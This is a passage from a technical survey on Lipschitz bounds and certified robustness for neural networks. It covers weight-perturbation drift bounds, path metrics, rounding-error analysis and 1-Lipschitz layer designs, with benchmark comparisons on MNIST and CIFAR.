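Diagonal scaling gives a bound of 3.37, between the enumerated value and the norm product. The bound is the exact worst case if the activations can have any slope between −1 and 1. Packard and Doyle's condition guarantees exactness for up to three full blocks, but the loop has five, so the computed bound for another network could exceed μ. Adams and colleagues' software can do this calculation, but it requires square blocks, so one has to pad the weight-error blocks with zeros.

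Adding the fact that activations never decrease closes the gap. The LipSDP condition needs one extra multiplier per weight matrix:

$$e^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i w_i(z_i - w_i) + \alpha\big(d^2 - \|a\|^2\big) + \beta\big(\|w\|^2 - b^2\big) \;\le\; \rho\, d^2.$$

With $\lambda_1 = 1.21$, $\lambda_2 = 2.31$, $\alpha = 0.2541$ and $\beta = 0.11$, this holds for $\rho = 5.3361$, whose square root is exactly 2.31.

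### When separate blocks help

Separate weight blocks help only if the activations also have separate blocks. If one unrestricted block covers a whole layer of activations, the worst case is again the norm product, 3.54.

Finer blocks can help when the errors have a known structure. Suppose rounding moves every weight by at most 0.1. With one block per weight vector, we must allow an error of norm 0.141, which gives a worst case of $2.141 \times 1.141 = 2.44$. With one block per weight, the worst case falls to 2.31, but using as many blocks as weights is practical only for small networks.

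Separate blocks give an overly conservative bound when errors are correlated. Multiplying the input weights by 1.04 and dividing the output weights by 1.04 leaves the function unchanged, so the formal constant is still 2. But blocks that treat the two errors, with norms 0.089 and 0.054, as independent give 2.20. Layers that share weights have the same problem, because one error appears in several places. Mushtaq and colleagues developed a μ bound for such repeated full blocks. Their bound uses a larger family of scalings than separate blocks allow, and in their fluid-flow example it was less conservative than earlier results that ignored the repetition.

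### A certified radius for the altered network

Drift uses up part of the margin before any input change occurs. If $m$ is the original network's margin, $D$ bounds the drift at $x$ and $\hat L$ bounds the altered network's Lipschitz constant, the certified radius is

$$r = \frac{m/\sqrt2 - D}{\hat L}.$$

For the two-neuron network at input 3, which needs no factor of $\sqrt2$, the radius is $(3 - 1.125)/2.31 = 0.81$, compared with 1.50 for exact weights.

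Another approach keeps the original network's Lipschitz constant and bounds the drift at the perturbed input instead. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) does this by replacing $\|x\|$ in a drift bound with $\|x\| + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the input change. In the example, the drift at distance $r$ is at most $0.375(3 + r)$ and the original output falls by at most $2r$, so the radius is 0.79.

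### Published bounds based on norms

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a drift bound for ReLU networks without biases. With $n$ weight matrices, it reads

$$\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\| \;\le\; e\,\|x\| \Big(\prod_k \|W^k\|\Big) \sum_k \frac{\|E^k\|}{\|W^k\|}, \qquad \text{if } \|E^k\| \le \tfrac1n\|W^k\| \text{ for every } k.$$

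The constant $e \approx 2.718$ allows for the growth of the norms, since $(1 + 1/n)^n$ is always below $e$. For the two-neuron network at input 3, this bound is 2.98, while the telescoping bound is 1.125. They used this bound to study how well networks generalise to new data, where a simple formula matters more than a tight bound.

Quantisation usually limits the error of each weight rather than the norm of a matrix. For this setting, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much the gap between two class scores can change. If every weight in one hidden layer moves by at most $\varepsilon$, each neuron's weighted sum in that layer changes by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. Later layers multiply this bound by their largest row sums of absolute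 weights.

The paper's formula for errors in all layers at once can give too small a bound. It finds the largest possible hidden values by raising every later weight by $\varepsilon$, which fails when some of those weights are negative. Suppose an input of 1 feeds two neurons with weights of 1, a third neuron combines them with weights 1 and −1, and both class scores equal its output. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula limits the drift of the gap between the scores to 0.044, but first-layer weights of 1.1 and 0.9, second-layer weights of 1.1 and −0.9, and output weights of 1.1 and 0.9 produce a gap of 0.08. Replacing the later weights with their absolute values before raising them makes the formula valid. The single-layer version doesn't have this problem.

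*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) treats all the weights as one vector $\theta$. If $L_\theta$ is the Lipschitz constant of the scores with respect to $\theta$, a change $\Delta\theta$ can alter the predicted class only if $m \le \sqrt2\,L_\theta\,\|\Delta\theta\|$. For changes in the last layer alone, $L_\theta$ is the length of the signal entering that layer, and the condition is exact.

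They pruned a ResNet-18 image classifier and followed one input with a margin of 2.55. With 10% of the weights removed, the right-hand side was 1.61, low enough for the condition to rule out a change of class. At 11% it was 5.40, which was too high to rule out a change, but the class did not change until 17%. Pruning does not choose the most harmful direction, so the gap between 11% and 17% is weak evidence of how tight the bound is. The 10% threshold is not proven, although the paper calls it provable, because they estimated $L_\theta$ by power iteration from the gradient at the original weights. That estimate can be too low for the same reasons as the sampled estimates in the first section.

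### The path-metric bound

Rescaling ReLU neurons can inflate bounds that measure the weight change directly, just as it inflates the layer-norm product. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, avoid this by comparing products of weights along paths. Let $\Phi(\theta)$ list, for every path from an input or a bias to an output, the product of the weights along it, including the bias if the path starts at one. If no weight changes sign, then

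$$\|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x)\|_1 \;\le\; \max(\|x\|_\infty, 1)\;\|\Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta')\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds absolute values and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ takes the largest. The theorem covers pooling, skip connections and batch normalisation, but not attention.

The two-neuron network has two paths, with products 2 and −1. Pruning the second neuron's output weight changes the second product to 0, so the path-metric bound at input 3 is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The output goes from 3 to 6, so the bound is exact. An older bound that Gonon and colleagues use for comparison gives 112. For the equivalent network $100\max(0, 0.02x) - \max(0, x)$, the older bound rises to 5,656, while the path-metric bound stays at 3.

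The sign condition is essential. The functions $\max(0, x)$ and $-\max(0, -x)$ both have a path product of 1, so the path metric between them is zero, but they differ everywhere except at $x = 0$.

A deep network has too many paths to list, but for pruning, or for rounding every weight towards zero, the metric equals $\|\Phi(\theta)\|_1 - \|\Phi(\theta')\|_1$. Each norm can be computed with one run of a modified network that uses the absolute values of the weights. One run took 15 milliseconds for a ResNet-18. Rounding to the nearest value moves some weights up and others down, so the difference of norms is only a lower bound and is unsafe to use as the metric. A safe alternative is to form a third network by taking the weight with the smaller absolute value from each corresponding pair, and then add its distances from the two networks.

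Gonon and colleagues tested the metric as a pruning rule, removing the weights that contribute least to the path norm. They pruned and then retrained a ResNet-18 that had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table compares this rule with the usual one, which removes the smallest weights.

| Weights removed | Path rule | Smallest weights | Smallest weights, after random rescaling |
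|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

The path rule gives the same accuracy with or without rescaling. These tests measure accuracy, not how close the bound comes to the actual drift. The path norm ignores cancellation between positive and negative paths, so the bound can be very loose for wide, deep networks.

### Rounding during the calculation

Rounding errors in a calculation can be rewritten as errors in the weights. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, show that the computed output equals the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. If each operation has a relative error of at most $u$ and a neuron has $n$ inputs, its weights change by a relative amount of at most

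$$\frac{nu}{1 - nu},$$

plus an allowance for the activation. The telescoping bound then converts these changes into drift.

In 16-bit half precision, $u$ is about 0.0005. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the formula gives 62%, which is too large for most certificates. In single precision, the formula gives 0.005%.

If the rounding errors average to zero and do not depend on earlier ones, $n$ can be replaced by about $\lambda\sqrt n$, but the result then holds only with a probability that depends on $\lambda$. Beuzeville and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ in their experiments. Their formula's lower bound on the probability is then $1 - 2e^{-1/2}$, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. Their fully connected test network has 897,000 weights, and for the result to hold for all of them at once with 99% probability, $\lambda$ must be about 6.2. The relative change for 784 inputs in half precision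 is then about 9%.

A third bound also assumes that the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, and it does not grow with $n$. On networks trained on FashionMNIST, it came closest to the measured errors. Trained weights may not satisfy that assumption, so a strict certificate has to use the first bound.

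## Training networks whose bounds are tight

Tightening the bound on a trained network does not move its decision boundary. In the ResNet-56 example from the first section, the margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid method can certify a radius larger than that at that image. By the certificate formula, every valid Lipschitz bound for that network is at least $10.2/(\sqrt2 \times 0.07) \approx 103$. Brau and colleagues conclude that training has to push the boundary away from the data, which ordinary training does not aim to do.

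### Why training changes the comparison

For a finished network, the smallest valid bound is the best one. During training, the bound acts as a constraint, and the optimiser minimises the loss over weights whose computed bound stays below a limit $L^*$. A loose bound then does harm only if it excludes functions that would fit the data better.

The two-neuron network $\max(0, 2x) - \max(0, x)$ has a product of layer norms equal to 3.162, but it computes the same function as the single neuron $\max(0, x)$, whose product is 1. A network whose product is limited to 1 can therefore still represent this function, though not with the first set of weights.

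The absolute value is a harder case. It has Lipschitz constant 1, and two ReLU neurons can compute it as $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. In any network with one hidden ReLU layer that computes $|x|$, let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the input and output weights of neuron $i$. To give the correct slopes far to the right and left, the products $p_i q_i$ must sum to 1 over neurons with positive $p_i$ and to −1 over neurons with negative $p_i$. So $\sum_i |p_i q_i| \ge 2$, and the product of the norms is at least 2 whatever the weights. LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of exactly 1 for the two-neuron network.

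Limiting the product of the layer norms therefore halves the maximum slope of the absolute-value functions that such a network can learn. A designer can avoid this by limiting the LipSDP bound instead, or by replacing ReLU with an activation that computes $|x|$ directly, for which the product is 1.

### Making every layer 1-Lipschitz

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network, and multiplying its output by $L^*$ changes the bound to $L^*$. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, write several such layers in the form $U\sigma(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $\sigma$ the activation. The simplest choice, *spectral normalisation*, sets $U = I$ and $W = V/\|V\|$, where training can change $V$ freely. This fixes only the largest singular value of $W$, at 1. The others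 can be much smaller, so a deep network may be far less sensitive than its bound allows.

*Orthogonal layers* make every singular value 1. Two standard formulas start from a free square matrix $V$ and the difference $A = V - V^\top$:

$$W = \exp(A) \qquad \text{or} \qquad W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

The second is the *Cayley transform*, which turns $A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ into the rotation $\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses reflections instead, with $W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$.

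*Almost-orthogonal layers* avoid matrix inverses and exponentials. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale each column of $V$:

$$W = V D^{-1/2}, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j |V^\top V|_{ij}.$$

In each row of $D - V^\top V$, the diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the others, so the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Hence $\|Vx\|^2 \le x^\top D x$ for every $x$, so $\|W\| \le 1$. If the columns of $V$ are already orthogonal, $W$ is exactly orthogonal, and trained weights end up close to orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) prints the exponent of $D$ as −1 instead of −1/2. An implementation that used −1 would turn the single weight 0.5 into 2, which violates the bound.

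Two further designs build the activation into a residual block. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the convex potential layer, whose constant of at most 1 the section on unusual layers proved. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) generalises it to *SDP-based Lipschitz layers* (SLL):

$$h \mapsto h - 2W T^{-1} \max(0,\, W^\top h + b),$$

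where $T$ is any positive diagonal matrix for which $T - W^\top W$ has no negative eigenvalue. The convex potential layer is the case $T = \|W\|^2 I$.

LipNeXt, the network of Hu and colleagues, uses the optimiser to keep its matrices orthogonal. Each training step multiplies an orthogonal matrix by $\exp(\Delta)$, where $\Delta^\top = -\Delta$, so the result stays orthogonal. The steps are small, so a few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough, and a singular value decomposition after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. A strict certificate should still use upper bounds on the norms of the final matrices.

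LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some neurons and leaves the others unchanged. This activation has a slope of 1 or −1 almost everywhere, so it preserves the length of small changes, as do square orthogonal matrices. A stack of layers that combine the two has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The product of the layers' norms is also 1, so no structured method can improve on it. With ReLU, the same matrices can give a loose bound because inactive neurons discard part of the change.

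### Parameterising the networks that satisfy LipSDP

LipSDP allows individual weight matrices to have large norms if the network as a whole is not too sensitive. Training under this constraint is harder because the condition is convex in the multipliers when the weights are fixed, but not jointly convex in the weights and multipliers.

Pauli and colleagues hold the multipliers fixed, which makes the condition convex in the weights when the activations' lowest slope is 0. Their method keeps two copies of the weights. Each round lowers the loss on the first copy, solves an SDP to find a nearby second copy that satisfies the limit, and updates a penalty that draws the copies together. The guarantee holds for the second copy throughout training, so that is the one to deploy. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, report that such methods,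 which solve an SDP every round, become too slow at around 1,000 neurons.

Wang and Manchester's *Sandwich layer* removes the SDP from training. It computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sqrt2\,A^\top \Psi\, \sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1} B\, h_{\text{in}} + b\big), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I,$$

where $\Psi$ is a positive diagonal matrix and a version of the Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$ from free parameters. To see why the layer is 1-Lipschitz, let $d$ be the change in its input, $w$ the change after the activation and $e$ the change in its output. The condition on $A$ and $B$ gives

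$$\|e\|^2 = 2\,w^\top \Psi^2 w - 2\,\|B^\top \Psi w\|^2.$$

The slope constraints, weighted by $\Psi^2$, give $w^\top \Psi^2 w \le \sqrt2\, w^\top \Psi B d$. With $s = \sqrt2\,B^\top \Psi w$, it follows that

$$\|e\|^2 \;\le\; 2\,s \cdot d - \|s\|^2 = \|d\|^2 - \|d - s\|^2 \;\le\; \|d\|^2.$$

In a stack of Sandwich layers, the matrix $A_{k-1}^\top\Psi_{k-1}$ at the end of one layer meets $\Psi_k^{-1}B_k$ at the start of the next. Merging them gives an ordinary feedforward network with weights

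$$W^k = 2\,\Psi_k^{-1} B_k A_{k-1}^\top \Psi_{k-1}.$$

Each weight matrix thus shares parameters with its neighbours. Wang and Manchester prove that a network satisfies the LipSDP condition, with positive multipliers, if and only if its weights have this form. Training with only ordinary gradient steps can therefore reach every network that satisfies this condition.

One test of the bounds' tightness was to fit a square wave, because a network can fit the jumps more closely when its slope is nearer the limit. With the slope limited to 10, the steepest slope found was 94% of the limit for Sandwich layers, 68% for SLL, 65% for orthogonal layers and 48% for almost-orthogonal ones. With the slope limited to 1, the product of the norms in the Sandwich network was 65.9, so a method that limited this product to 1 would have rejected those weights.

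Juston and colleagues extend the complete parameterisation to residual blocks with several inner layers and report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 small, mostly tabular datasets.

### Penalising the product

The third approach is to add the product of the layer norms to the loss, so that training tightens the bound. Kuang and colleagues motivate this with the earlier linear networks whose square matrices multiply to the identity, $W_n \cdots W_1 = I$. The product of their norms, $K$, is exact only if each matrix stretches every direction equally, which means that its largest and smallest singular values are equal and its *condition number* is 1.

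The proof is short, and it also shows that $K$ is exact at its minimum:

1. A product of norms is never below the norm of the product, so $K \ge \|I\| = 1$. Setting every matrix to the identity gives $K = 1$, so the minimum is 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant.
2. Suppose $K = 1$. The other matrices multiply to $W_n^{-1}$, so the product of their norms is at least $\|W_n^{-1}\|$. Hence $1 = K \ge \|W_n\|\,\|W_n^{-1}\|$. The right-hand side is the condition number of $W_n$, which cannot be below 1, so it equals 1. Moving matrices from one end of the product to the other still gives the identity, so the argument applies to each of them in turn.
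3. Conversely, a matrix with condition number 1 is an orthogonal matrix times a number. If all the matrices have this form, the sizes of those numbers multiply to 1, and so do the norms.

The earlier example used $\mathrm{diag}(t, 1/t)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1/t, t)$ with $t = 2$. Lowering $t$ to 1 reduces the product of the norms from 4 to 1 and leaves the function unchanged, so a penalty can tighten the bound without worsening the fit.

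For other linear functions, the minimum product of norms still equals the Lipschitz constant, because one matrix can compute the whole function while the rest are identities. The condition numbers then need not be 1. For ReLU networks, the minimum product can exceed the Lipschitz constant. In the absolute-value example, the minimum product is 2 and the Lipschitz constant is 1, and no penalty can close that gap with one hidden layer.

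Kuang and colleagues therefore also change the activation. Their *quadrature* activation replaces each number $v$ with the pair $(\cos v, \sin v)$. The derivative of the pair is $(-\sin v, \cos v)$, which always has length 1, so the activation preserves the length of small changes and no neuron can be dead. A layer computes

$$y \mapsto A\Lambda\cos(\Lambda^{-1}y) + B\Lambda\sin(\Lambda^{-1}y),$$

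where $\Lambda$ is a trainable positive diagonal matrix. The bound is the norm of the first weight matrix times the norm of the combined matrix $(A \;\; B)$ in each layer.

The hidden layers need no biases, because a shifted sine is a combination of an unshifted sine and cosine. In this quadrature form, both coefficients of the earlier network $\sin(x) + \sin(x + \pi)$ are zero, so the product falls from 2 to the correct value of 0. Other cancellations are still possible, and only the penalty discourages them. For example, two identical neurons with output weights 1 and −1 compute $\sin x - \sin x = 0$ but have a product of 2.

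Training minimises the loss plus a penalty $\mu K$. Every 200 steps, the method multiplies $\mu$ by $K/L^*$, so $\mu$ grows while the product $K$ is above its limit $L^*$ and shrinks while $K$ is below it.

### The 2026 comparison on MNIST

Kuang and colleagues trained small MNIST classifiers, with hidden layers or residual blocks of 100 neurons, at ten limits between 10 and 100. The table shows the training loss at five of these limits. The loss is *cross-entropy*, which falls towards zero as the correct class's score rises further above the others.

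| Limit | Quadrature, penalty | ReLU, penalty | Sandwich | Convex potential | SLL | Almost-orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻² |
| 16.7 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 27.8 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 59.9 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
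| 100 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Convex potential layers had the lowest loss at the three tightest of the ten limits, and the quadrature network had the lowest loss at the other seven. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit.

The ReLU column separates the effect of the penalty from that of the activation. At a limit of 10, the penalised ReLU network had six times the loss of the quadrature network and did worse than every structured method except almost-orthogonal layers. At limits of 59.9 and above, it beat Sandwich layers too. Penalising the product is therefore enough to compete with LipSDP at loose limits, but at tight limits the method depends on its activation.

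The differences in loss look smaller when converted into certified radii. If one rival class dominates, a loss of $\epsilon$ corresponds to a margin of roughly $-\ln \epsilon$. At a limit of 100, the quadrature network's loss is 2.5 times lower than the Sandwich network's, but the margins are about 18.6 and 17.7, so the radii are about 0.132 and 0.125. At a limit of 10, the radii are about 0.57 for convex potential layers and 0.53 for quadrature. These rough figures for training images suggest that the largest certificates come from the tight limits, where the product-based method did not perform best.

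The limit affects the radii in this way because multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so every radius stays the same. Raising the limit only lets the network reach a low loss with a smaller radius.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Kuang and colleagues report no certified accuracy, and they left out orthogonal networks with sorting activations, an obvious competitor, because they took too long to train. The average loss for the penalised networks includes only steps at which the product was within its limit. At the end of training, the product for one quadrature network was 0.23% above its limit, so that network's certificate would have to use the computed product rather than the limit.

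They also trained *autoencoders*, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it, with the Lipschitz constant limited to 1. With between 8 and 128 numbers per image, the quadrature network's error on the training images was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method. The other seven methods, including the sorting activations, matched PCA or did worse. The penalised ReLU network was among these, with an error 11% above PCA's at 32 numbers, so the activation again accounts for the gain. Each network's limit holds in a norm learned during training, so it is not a Euclidean certificate.

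### Certified accuracy on larger image sets

Researchers usually report certified robust accuracy at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. The smallest radius is equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness steps, or every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about two-thirds of a step.

LipNeXt has some of the highest certified accuracies published for Lipschitz networks. The table gives Hu and colleagues' results in per cent. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are sets of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes. "Generated" means that training also used images from a generative model.

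| Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | at 0.282 | at 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, generated | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported | not reported |

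A separate ImageNet model, trained for a radius of 1, certified 22.4% of images at that radius and classified 41.0% correctly.

### What the choice of bound contributed

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a set of CIFAR-10 networks with 59 to 83 million parameters, all trained with generated images. At radius 0.141, six kinds of parameterised layer certified between 76.4% and 78.3% of the test images, a range of about two points. The block reflector did best, and SLL reached 76.8%. A network labelled "Lip-reg" did nearly as well as the block reflector, at 78.1%. It appears to use the method of LiResNet, an earlier design that penalises the product of its blocks' constants.

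Other choices mattered more:

- **Data.** Adding generated images raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 0.141. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.
- **Architecture and training together.** The largest early SLL network, with 236 million parameters, certified 64.8%. The later SLL network in the comparison above, with 83 million, certified 12 points more with the same kind of layer.
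- **Size.** On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.
- **Loss.** An almost-orthogonal network certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 at radius 0.424 without generated images, more than LipNeXt's 43.3%, but its ordinary accuracy was only 71.6%.

The loss alone can produce that last trade-off. With a 1-Lipschitz network, a certificate at radius 0.141 requires a margin of 0.20. Brau and colleagues describe a common loss that subtracts an offset of this size from the correct class's score, then divides all the scores by a *temperature* before computing the cross-entropy. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. If the network's Lipschitz limit is fixed, raising the temperature has the same effect on the scores as tightening the limit.

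None of these image experiments changes only the bound. Most of the designs still use a product of layer or block constants as the certificate, and differ in how training controls those constants. The experiments therefore cannot show how much a LipSDP bound for the whole network would help at this scale.

### Structured layers or simple products

The best evidence for structured parameterisations comes from comparisons between networks of the same design. On CIFAR-100, Wang and Manchester compared three kinds of layer in a network with 48 million parameters. Under a strong set of attacks at radius 0.141, accuracy was 48.5% with Sandwich layers, 42.5% with orthogonal layers and 26.5% with almost-orthogonal layers. These figures are not certificates, because *LiST* (2026) explains that accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound.

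Sandwich layers also need fewer parameters. On Tiny-ImageNet, a Sandwich network with 39 million parameters certified 24.7% of images at radius 0.141, compared with 23.0% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion. On CIFAR-100, though, an SLL network nine times as large did slightly better, with 36.5% against the Sandwich network's 35.3%.

The extra freedom should help most when a network struggles to fit its training data. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally find fitting harder than generalising. Very large ones can find generalising harder, which more expressive layers would not fix. Hu and colleagues found that further enlarging LipNeXt raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy until they added generated images.

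A hard constraint also guarantees that the limit holds for any parameter values, in exact arithmetic. Wei and colleagues use this in control. They fix a Lipschitz limit before training, which lets them bound the network's higher derivatives and verify a learned controller faster. A penalty does not guarantee the limit, so it must be checked after training.

Simple products are easier to compute because they need no matrix inverses or multipliers, and easier to extend because they work with sorting, pooling and any other layer with a known constant. They can be loose, depending on the activation. If the activation preserves the length of small changes and the weights are close to orthogonal, the product is already nearly exact, and a structured bound can be only slightly tighter. The absolute-value example and the MNIST results both suggest that structured layers are better for a network that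 must use ReLU under a tight limit.
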